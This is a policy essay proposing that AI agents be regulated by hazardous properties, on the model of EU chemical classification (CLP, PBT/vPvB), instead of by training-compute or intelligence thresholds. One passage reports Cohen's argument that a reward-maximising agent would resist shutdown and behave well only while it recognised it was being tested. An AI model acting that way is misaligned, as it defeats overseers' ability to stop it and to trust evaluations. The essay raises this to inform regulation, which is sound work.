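# Regulating AI agents by hazardous properties instead of intelligence thresholds

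## How chemical law classifies substances by hazard

Chemical law in much of the world bases duties on what a substance can do. A liquid that ignites easily must carry a flame symbol and a warning, whether factories have used it for a century or a company invented it last month. A law on AI agents could likewise impose duties when an agent can keep running after an order to stop, earn enough to pay its own costs, publish without anyone's approval, or take serious actions when nobody can step in. The more familiar way to regulate advanced AI is to set a threshold on intelligence, or on a stand-in for it such as the amount of computation used in training.

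An AI agent is a model together with the software, tools, accounts and permissions that let it act. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. With a program that runs it in a loop, a web browser, an email account and a payment card, it can book a flight or file a complaint. Two agents can share one model and still differ in most of the ways that matter to a regulator. For example, one might draft replies for a clerk to send, while the other sends its own replies all night. The term "deployment" therefore refers to one agent as somebody actually runs it, including its host, permissions, budget and supervision. An agent's "principal" is the person or organisation legally answerable for it.

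### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given the hazard and the actual exposure. Drain cleaner can burn skin whether it is in a locked cupboard or on the kitchen floor next to a toddler, but the risk is higher on the floor. The practical reason to classify by hazard is that the manufacturer has to print the label before anyone knows where the bottle will end up. Regulators and industry have long disagreed about how far the law should go on hazard alone.

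### From data to label

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a United Nations scheme that gives countries common hazard criteria and label elements. It has no legal force until governments write it into national law, and they have considerable choice in how they do so. UNITAR's *Model Legislation for the Implementation of the Globally Harmonized System* (2025), a template that the UN's training and research institute designed with Caribbean states in mind, describes options such as adopting acute toxicity categories 1 to 4 but not category 5, the mildest, or leaving out hazards to aquatic life. A country also has to choose an edition, since the UN publishes a new one every two years. Argentina wrote the fifth revision into its workplace rules in 2015, and Colombia adopted the sixth in 2018.

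The European Union implements the GHS through its 2008 Regulation on Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP), which needs updating as the GHS changes. In August, Moseley (2026) reported in *EU CLP Update* that the European Commission had proposed another round of changes to match recent GHS revisions.

To classify a substance, the manufacturer or importer first gathers the available data, including laboratory tests, predictions from its molecular structure, results for similar substances, and accident records. The company then compares the data with written criteria. If the substance meets them, it goes into a hazard class, which names the kind of harm, and usually into a category within that class, which gives the degree. The class and category determine the label, including its wording. When significant new data become available, the company must repeat the evaluation.

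The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023), for example, created hazard classes for endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. Category 1 requires evidence of hormonal activity, of an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring, and of a biologically plausible link between the two. If the evidence covers all of this but is not convincing enough for category 1, the substance goes into category 2. Suppliers cannot choose the wording of the hazard label. For harm to the environment, a category 1 label carries the word "Danger" and the statement "May cause endocrine disruption in the environment". A category 2 label carries "Warning" and "Suspected of causing endocrine disruption in the environment".

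The categories in this class rank the strength of the evidence, while those for acute toxicity rank how small a dose causes harm. Anyone who borrows the word "category" for another field has to choose between these meanings, because a severe hazard with weak evidence calls for different duties than a mild hazard with strong evidence.

Mixtures have their own rules because most products are mixtures and few companies test the finished product for every hazard. A mixture counts as a category 1 endocrine disruptor if a category 1 ingredient makes up at least 0.1% of it. The threshold for a category 2 ingredient is 1%. If there are good data on a similar mixture, the supplier can use them to classify its own under the GHS's bridging principles.

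### A worked example: persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances

Some substances resist breakdown, build up in living tissue and poison animals at the top of the food chain years after their release. EU law calls them persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). Annex XIII to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, sets the test for them. The numbers below come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 253/2011* (2011), which replaced the annex, and the 2023 amendment to CLP repeats them. The right-hand column gives the test for a related group, very persistent and very bioaccumulative substances (vPvB).

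| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in seawater | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor in aquatic species | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
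| Long-term toxicity to aquatic life | effects below 0.01 mg per litre, or another route described below | no requirement |

A substance's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to degrade, and the substance counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds the limit in any of the five settings. The bioconcentration factor is the substance's concentration in an animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. The usual measure of toxicity is the no-observed-effect concentration, the highest concentration in a long-term test at which the animals show no effect. A substance also counts as toxic if it is already classified as a carcinogen or mutagen (category 1A or 1B), as toxic for reproduction (1A, 1B or 2), or as damaging to organs after repeated exposure (1 or 2). The CLP version, unlike the 2011 text, also counts a substance as toxic if it is classified as a category 1 endocrine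 disruptor.

A hypothetical solvent has a half-life of 50 days in river water, a bioconcentration factor of 3,000 and a no-observed-effect concentration of 0.005 mg per litre. It meets all three criteria for a persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substance. It is not very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), because that requires a half-life above 60 days and a bioconcentration factor above 5,000. If its no-observed-effect concentration were 0.02 mg per litre and it had no other toxicity classification, it would no longer be PBT, even though it would persist and accumulate just as much. If its half-life were 70 days and its bioconcentration factor 6,000, it would be vPvB regardless of the toxicity results.

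The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (first edition, 2008) recommends starting with cheap screening tests. If the results leave doubt, the company normally assesses persistence first, then bioaccumulation, then toxicity. This order reduces animal testing, because a substance that breaks down quickly doesn't need to be tested on fish. A company can also accept that its substance is PBT without completing the assessment, and take on the resulting duties.

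Unlike PBT classification, vPvB classification does not require evidence of toxicity. A toxicity test shows what happens at a known concentration. To derive a safe environmental level from that result, a regulator needs an upper limit on the concentration that animals and people will encounter, and these substances have no such limit. According to ECHA's draft guidance of January 2017, levels may become high and unpredictable over long periods, and stopping emissions will not necessarily reduce them. Harm might therefore follow even where laboratory tests found no toxicity. For this reason, Annex I to REACH, in the copy at reachonline.eu, treats the ordinary assessment of long-term effects and exposure as too unreliable for both PBT and vPvB substances. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reached the same conclusion for veterinary products.

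A clean toxicity result is weak reassurance, and the law does not require evidence of toxicity to classify a substance as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). It generally sets stricter cut-offs for persistence and bioaccumulation instead, but in seawater and marine sediment the cut-offs for "persistent" and "very persistent" are identical, so only the bioaccumulation cut-off is higher. According to a footnote in the 2017 draft, newer methods could narrow the uncertainty. The vPvB category is probably the most interesting part of chemical law for someone drafting rules on AI agents. It is a working precedent for placing duties on something nobody has shown to be harmful, because any harm would be very hard to reverse.

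Assessors have to weigh all the relevant evidence together, and this can override the cut-offs in the table. In 2023 the EU identified bis(4-chlorophenyl) sulphone (BCPS) as vPvB even though its bioconcentration factor in fish was 82, far below the cut-off of 5,000. The fish test doesn't measure accumulation in birds and mammals, and ECHA's *Examples for substances that were identified as PBT/vPvB* (2023) lists the evidence that outweighed it. BCPS was found in people and in wildlife at several levels of the food chain. Guillemots, cormorants and seals carried more of it than the fish they ate, and in rats it showed a high affinity for fatty tissue.

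The PBT and vPvB classes have no categories, so a substance can't be classified as a "suspected PBT" the way it can as a suspected endocrine disruptor. The European Commission rejected a "suspected" category when it adopted the new classes in December 2022. It reasoned that meeting the criteria already takes strong evidence, and that a lower tier based on screening data would include too many substances.

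### Lists of names and tonnage thresholds

Chemical law uses both criteria that anyone can apply to any substance and lists of named substances. Under the GHS, a national authority can publish an official list that assigns particular substances a class and category. Under UNITAR's template, a country can choose whether the list binds suppliers or only advises them. The EU's list is binding. For everything else, suppliers classify their own products.

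Some of the heaviest duties come from a different list, Annex XIV to REACH, which names substances that companies may not use without authorisation. The aim is to replace these substances where that is economically and technically feasible. PBT and vPvB substances qualify for Annex XIV, but someone must propose each one and take it through a procedure before it is listed. A hazardous property therefore leads directly to a label, but the strictest controls apply only after an official decision about a named substance.

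REACH also sets thresholds by quantity. A company must gather a standard set of information on a substance once it makes or imports one tonne or more a year, according to *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025). From 10 tonnes, it generally has to carry out a chemical safety assessment, which includes the PBT and vPvB assessment. From 100 tonnes, it has to supply data on bioconcentration in aquatic species, unless it has grounds for a waiver. The last threshold is 1,000 tonnes.

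Tonnage is a rough guide to how much of a substance people and rivers are likely to be exposed to, but not to whether it is dangerous. It also determines how thoroughly a company must investigate the substance. CLP's criteria apply whether or not a substance is registered under REACH, but applying them requires data, so the tonnage threshold still affects hazard classification. Under the 2008 guidance, a company without bioaccumulation data could treat a substance below 100 tonnes as not bioaccumulative if its log Kow (a measure of how strongly it prefers a fatty solvent to water) was 4.5 or less and nothing suggested an unusual route into the body. BCPS has a log Kow of 3.9, so a small producer with no field data could have treated it as not bioaccumulative without taking measurements in animals.

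Umweltbundesamt's *REACH* (2023), a study from the German environment agency, checked 13,405 chemical structures from the REACH database, as of September 2019, for a similar combination of properties, with mobility in water replacing bioaccumulation. About 27% did not meet the criteria. The assessors could reach no final conclusion on 67%, partly because data was insufficient. Any scheme that classifies by demonstrated properties will leave many cases undecided, and how it treats them matters about as much as where it sets the cut-offs.

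### The 2023 hazard classes and the reform of REACH

The 2023 amendment was the EU's largest recent addition to its hazard classes, and it went further than the GHS. It added classes to CLP for endocrine disruption in humans and in the environment, for PBT and vPvB substances, and for persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) and very persistent, very mobile (vPvM) substances. Mobile substances are a concern because they travel with water and pass through treatment plants into the drinking supply. Labels for the new classes have no pictogram because the classes are not yet part of the GHS, and the Commission preferred to wait for the UN to agree on one.

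The regulation required new substances to comply by May 2025 and those already on the market by November 2026, while mixtures on sale before May 2026 have until May 2028. ECHA's podcast reported that the EU's Risk Assessment Committee issued its first opinion using any of the new classes, on a vPvB substance, in December 2025, three years after the Commission adopted the text. New hazard classes take a long time to reach products, even when, as here, the criteria are copied from an annex that regulators had applied for over a decade.

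REACH has not been updated to match the new hazard classes. The Commission announced a revision in 2020 and postponed it several times. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's own scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. Officials now plan to adjust the regulation through committee procedure, without reopening the law. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, suggests updating the registration data requirements for the new classes this way. The EU created the classes first and is still working out how to make companies produce the data needed to assign substances to them. In August The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle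 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) still described major changes to REACH as unlikely in the near future. Labelling reform has progressed further, and the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) announced a deal on simpler rules in June.

According to the Council's note, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks. They found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and that 16% of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. Direct online sales from abroad make inspection harder. A regulator of agents that run on foreign servers should expect at least as much trouble with enforcement.

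### The analogy with AI

Leigh Dodds's 2020 blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* is an early attempt to apply chemical law to AI, offered as a thought experiment. It starts from the REACH principle of "no data, no market", under which companies are responsible for collecting data and showing that their substances are safe. For well-defined uses, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, Dodds suggested that companies should register their systems with a standard set of documents, test them by agreed protocols and share both data and costs. The idea of sharing comes from the chemical rules on animal testing, which push companies that register the same substance to pool their results so that nobody repeats an experiment on animals. Dodds also suggested that trained models might become available for others to reuse after a period,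 much as other firms may eventually manufacture a medicine.

Dodds saw several of the difficulties. Training data often raise privacy problems that toxicity data do not. It might be better to ban some uses than to register them. Pooling data is useful only where many systems need similar data, which may be true of few applications.

The post borrows chemical law's registration, testing and data sharing, but not its hazard classes. Dodds's scheme covers a system based on how a company uses it. A driving system would have to register because it drives, and the scheme has no written criterion or cut-off for what the system can do.

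## What AI laws use as a trigger now: training compute and general capability

Since Dodds wrote that post, the European Union, California and New York have adopted AI laws that set a numerical cut-off for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU uses the cut-off to support a broader legal test of capability, while the two American states use it together with a company's revenue. Other proposals try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence directly, or would regulate any company that spends enough on AI research.

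### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's performance, in operations per second, is more like the car's speed.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

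training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this estimate with a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. The detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more, so the simple formula is good enough for most purposes.

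A regulator who doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak (the usual range is 20% to 60%), those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that companies report both figures and that regulators take the geometric mean.

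Deciding which computation to include takes more judgement. Erben and colleagues would count any that directly changes the final model, but not failed experiments. They would also exclude the compute used to produce synthetic data (training text written by another model), because anyone can reuse that data for a different model. Recital 111 to the EU's AI Act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The total is also unclear when a company builds one large model out of ten existing ones that each took 10^25 FLOP. It could be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, depending on the rule. Erben and colleagues would use the figure for the largest of the ten, though they admit that a company could hide compute this way.

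### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) describe this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market.

Under the July 2026 consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the company can contest this presumption by showing from the model's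 actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold can still enter the class. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but had not done so as of July 2026.

The legal test compares models with one another. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that met this standard in 2024 may not meet it now, even though it can still do everything it could do then and people may have since connected it to more tools. Chemical hazard classes don't depend on this kind of comparison, so a solvent is still classed as flammable after someone invents a more flammable one.

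When the Commission designates a model by decision, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists these as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

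Annex XIII's criterion on benchmarks also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The AI Act Service Desk wrote in published answers to companies that either can be decisive for designation. This is the closest the Act comes to classifying a model by a hazardous property. But Annex XIII sets no cut-off for autonomy and defines no levels of it. The criterion also has no effect until officials designate a specific model, much as they must list each substance in Annex XIV to REACH.

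A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run starts, when there is no model to test yet. The company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

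The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals together spanned 25 to 2,007 models. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the existing one would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In their view, a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

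### American thresholds

American lawmakers mostly chose a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations from the start. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25, is therefore above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | over 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
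| EU AI Act (2024) | over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | in force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | the same two figures, after amendment | due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

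California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025, but the governor signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

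### The case for compute

The best defence of compute thresholds dates from 2024, when the executive order was still in force. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most practical measure for deciding which models to examine. A developer can estimate it before training begins and knows it before release. The calculation takes little work, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Evasion is difficult because using less compute generally produces a less capable model. Because the cost of training rises in proportion to compute, start-ups and university laboratories fall below the threshold without needing an exemption.

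Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They wanted to use it as an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, with the safeguards a company needs depending on the test results. Compute would then serve much the same purpose as REACH's tonnage bands.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared the month after Newsom's veto, argued that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and relied on dangerous capabilities directly, someone would have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that plainly posed no such danger. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. This is a good argument against testing every model for help with bioweapons, but a weaker one against checking facts that are cheap to establish, such as whether an agent has a payment account.

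 It has less force against facts that are cheap to establish, such as whether an agent has a payment account.

Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly produced better predictions of text. Compute also weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task, which matters to a regulator concerned with one particular ability.

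The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force now takes about 1.2 × 10^24. The largest training runs have also been growing four- to five-fold a year. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models, while the models it misses become more capable. Regulators would need to raise the threshold to follow the frontier, or lower it to keep catching the same level of capability.

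### Run-time reasoning, distillation and agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better with more computing power and time per question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is fixed by the time a model is released, so it cannot reflect how long someone later lets the model work.

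Transformer suggested also counting reinforcement learning, or even the compute used at run time. Counting reinforcement learning is feasible. In 2024 Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. For DeepSeek's R1 model, later training then took up roughly 20% of the compute. The 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote, includes later training by default. Users decide how much run-time compute to use after release, so a threshold that included it would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that the developer knows the figure in advance.

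Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the small model's compute total includes the compute used to run the larger model during distillation, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can therefore gain considerable ability while its total rises little. Training on synthetic data has a similar effect. In one experiment the study describes, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with about 2% more compute.

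The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is also covered, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work.

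According to the Joint Research Centre's study, compute thresholds would stop working as a way to anticipate danger if companies kept the same base models and improved them through later training using little compute. In 2025 the study found no sign of this, since training runs were still growing.

Better accounting would not help with agents, however. Suppose one company uses Llama 3.1 405B to summarise meeting notes, and another gives the same model a server account, a payment card and permission to send email at any hour. The model's training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases, so the AI Act's presumption applies to the model behind both deployments and SB 53's threshold applies to neither. A third company could give the same permissions to a model too small for any compute threshold to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related point about systems in which dozens or hundreds of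 small models work in parallel. There is no good reason to assume such a system is safer than one large model just because each part took less compute to train.

### Defining AGI and superintelligence

A law could instead name the level of intelligence that worries people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system with roughly the intelligence of the median human, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that far surpasses this across a broad range of tasks. It places both on a continuous scale, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. The paper treats precise thresholds as unnecessary because the scale is continuous. That is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but a law needs a precise threshold so that companies know whether they are under a legal duty. Nobody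 can calculate the score exactly, because the weights depend on an uncomputable measure of simplicity.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers something closer to a statutory criterion. Its superintelligence level requires an agent to beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks tested. For each family, the margin is:

margin = (agent's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

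Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The paper suggests a margin of at least 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Suppose an agent averages 82 points, the experts average 80, and s is 10. The agent passes with 100 tasks, because the margin is 2, but fails with 25, because the margin is only 1. The formula measures how sure the tester can be that the agent is better, so even a tiny lead will pass if the test is long enough. The definition also requires accelerating self-improvement and near-maximum scores for coordination and physical embodiment, which seems to exclude any system that operates only on computers, however capable it is.

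The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the term for systems that are high in all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but its narrow scope would make it unlikely to escape human control. Separating the three components is more useful to a regulator than a single scale, because each can have its own safeguard. For example, an operator can restrict an agent's access to the outside world, or use a less capable model when the task is easy.

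As a legal trigger, though, the combination misses agents that are not AGI but can still do damage, such as one of middling intelligence with a bank account and no supervisor. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes a scale of autonomy that runs from a single automated task under direct oversight to every task with no oversight. It also reports that Morris and colleagues (2023) expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as systems become more general, while later work holds that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. The two Llama deployments above support the second view, at least for permissions, because they have the same capability but only one can spend money.

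A law could instead set its cut-off on a benchmark, but benchmarks go out of date quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, so a law with a trigger of 50% would have covered no model. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. With a score so close to the maximum, the test could no longer measure how much stronger the next model was.

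Legislators could let an agency replace old benchmarks, and the AI Act does let the Commission supplement them. But with each replacement, someone must decide again which score on the new test matches the old cut-off. Chemical regulators have found it easier to set a threshold for persistence, because a half-life of 60 days in seawater means the same thing however many new substances chemists invent. A mathematics score is also a strange basis for duties about agents, since it doesn't indicate whether an agent will stop when told to.

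### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these measurement problems by regulating the developer. Their illustrative statute covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous year, or plan to in the current one. The research must aim at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This is still a definition of general capability, but it describes the purpose of the research, so nobody has to measure whether a model has reached that level.

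Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators without technical training can understand a spending figure. A company-based law can also address dangers that no model threshold covers, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. It doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is developing. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Chemicals are more like medicines in this respect, but agents are more like banks because an operator can change an agent's abilities in an afternoon.

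One objection is that a company could split its research spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. The paper responds that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests for common control in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right for the largest developers. The financial measure also matters, because SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue. A laboratory that spends billions of investors' money before selling anything would escape those duties, but a test based on research spending would cover it.

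The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading companies will still create distinctive risks and need their own rules, but they concede that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier. This gap is large for agents, because the person running one is often a customer of the developer or someone who downloaded a model for free, and a hobbyist with a rented server will never meet a spending threshold.

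Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against triggers based on dangerous properties, the approach that chemical law would suggest. They point out that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. One purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before the danger is clear. A law that applies only after someone has found a dangerous property would come too late for that, and it would give developers a reason not to look for one.

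Chemical regulation faces that last problem too, and REACH's tonnage bands are one answer to it, since they apply whether or not a company suspects a hazard. The other objections are strongest for traits such as a tendency to deceive, which develop inside a model and may be unknown to its developer. They are weaker for an agent's permissions, because somebody chose those and an inspector can look them up. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow in a footnote that it might be reasonable to place duties on any developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities or tendencies, if lawmakers draft the trigger cautiously.

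## Choosing which properties of agents should carry duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that experts disagree about which properties make an AI system dangerous. Drafters can't wait for them to agree, but they can set criteria that a property must meet before it triggers a legal duty. Being an agent is too broad a property to use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that EU law has no formal definition of an AI agent. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", which covers software whether it requires human approval for every step or for none. A useful property has to distinguish between these two cases.

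### Four tests for a candidate property

A property that carries a duty should contribute causally to harm. Removing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged should make harm less likely, smaller or easier to undo. Suppose agents that run at night cause more accidents than agents that run by day. The likely cause is that nobody is watching them, so a duty triggered by the hour would target the wrong property.

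An outsider, such as an inspector or insurer, should also be able to measure any property that carries duties and reach roughly the same answer as the developer, without relying on the developer's word. For example, anyone with access to an agent can time how long it takes to shut down, but it is much harder to establish what its designers intended.

A property that carries duties should be able to vary independently of intelligence, so that a simple agent can have a lot of it and a highly intelligent one none. Some correlation is tolerable, but if every new model scores higher on the property than the last, the law in effect sets an intelligence threshold, and regulators will have to keep moving the cut-off.

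Finally, a company should not be able to escape a duty by rewriting a contract or a job description while the agent behaves as before. It may escape the duty by actually removing the hazardous property, for example by fitting a working off switch, because that is the law's purpose. *Can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI developers will evade rules as exporters have long evaded controls, by staying just below a threshold or redesigning the product. Probably no property is immune to such evasion, but some are much harder to pretend to remove than others.

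### What researchers have proposed

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the most restrictive proposal. It would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to choose actions that bring the most reward.

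Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very competent reward-maximiser would protect its supply of reward, so it would probably try to stop people from switching it off. Safety tests would not help, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

If this argument is right, long-term planning easily passes the causal test. It is much harder to measure. When the interviewer asked whether chatbots were reinforcement learners or imitators of human text, Cohen said that nobody really knew, then classed them as weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitation. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the definition probably covers more models than it did in 2024, but inspectors still have no agreed way to measure how far ahead a language model plans. The ban also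 applies only above some level of capability, so half of its trigger is an intelligence threshold. To set that level, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to reach them, with training compute as a crude stand-in, and accepted that the ban would catch some harmless agents.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without consulting a person, because a sequence of thousands of actions might be harmful even if each action is harmless by itself. Under the simplest version of the rule, a sequence of T actions is acceptable once there is good evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are very safe. For example, if agents have a record of operating safely for up to 99 actions, the regulator allows 100, after which the agent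 must stop or consult someone. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit, an explanation of how actions count towards it, and safety evidence from shorter sequences.

A regulator could raise the limit from 100 actions to a million this way without any single step looking reckless. Osogami wants the expansion to be slow and offers the rule only as a baseline. The rule is easy to measure, because an outsider can check a log of actions, and it applies equally to clever and stupid agents. But it does badly on the paper test, because the developer decides what counts as an action. If an agent finds 50 suppliers, writes to each and places 50 orders, the developer could count that as 150 actions or as one action called "restock". Osogami suggests counting only actions with a tangible effect outside the agent, which would help if the regulator wrote the counting rule.

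*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating "agency", which it treats as separate from intelligence and divides into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A rigid agent keeps the same preferences and habits whatever the task requires. An independent agent makes reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. A persistent agent tries new strategies when its first attempt at a goal fails. If regulators could measure these properties, they could require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and impose an absolute ceiling, and insurers could charge more for agents with high agency. For example, an agent that helps run a power grid might have to score low on rigidity and independence but high on persistence, to make it reliable.

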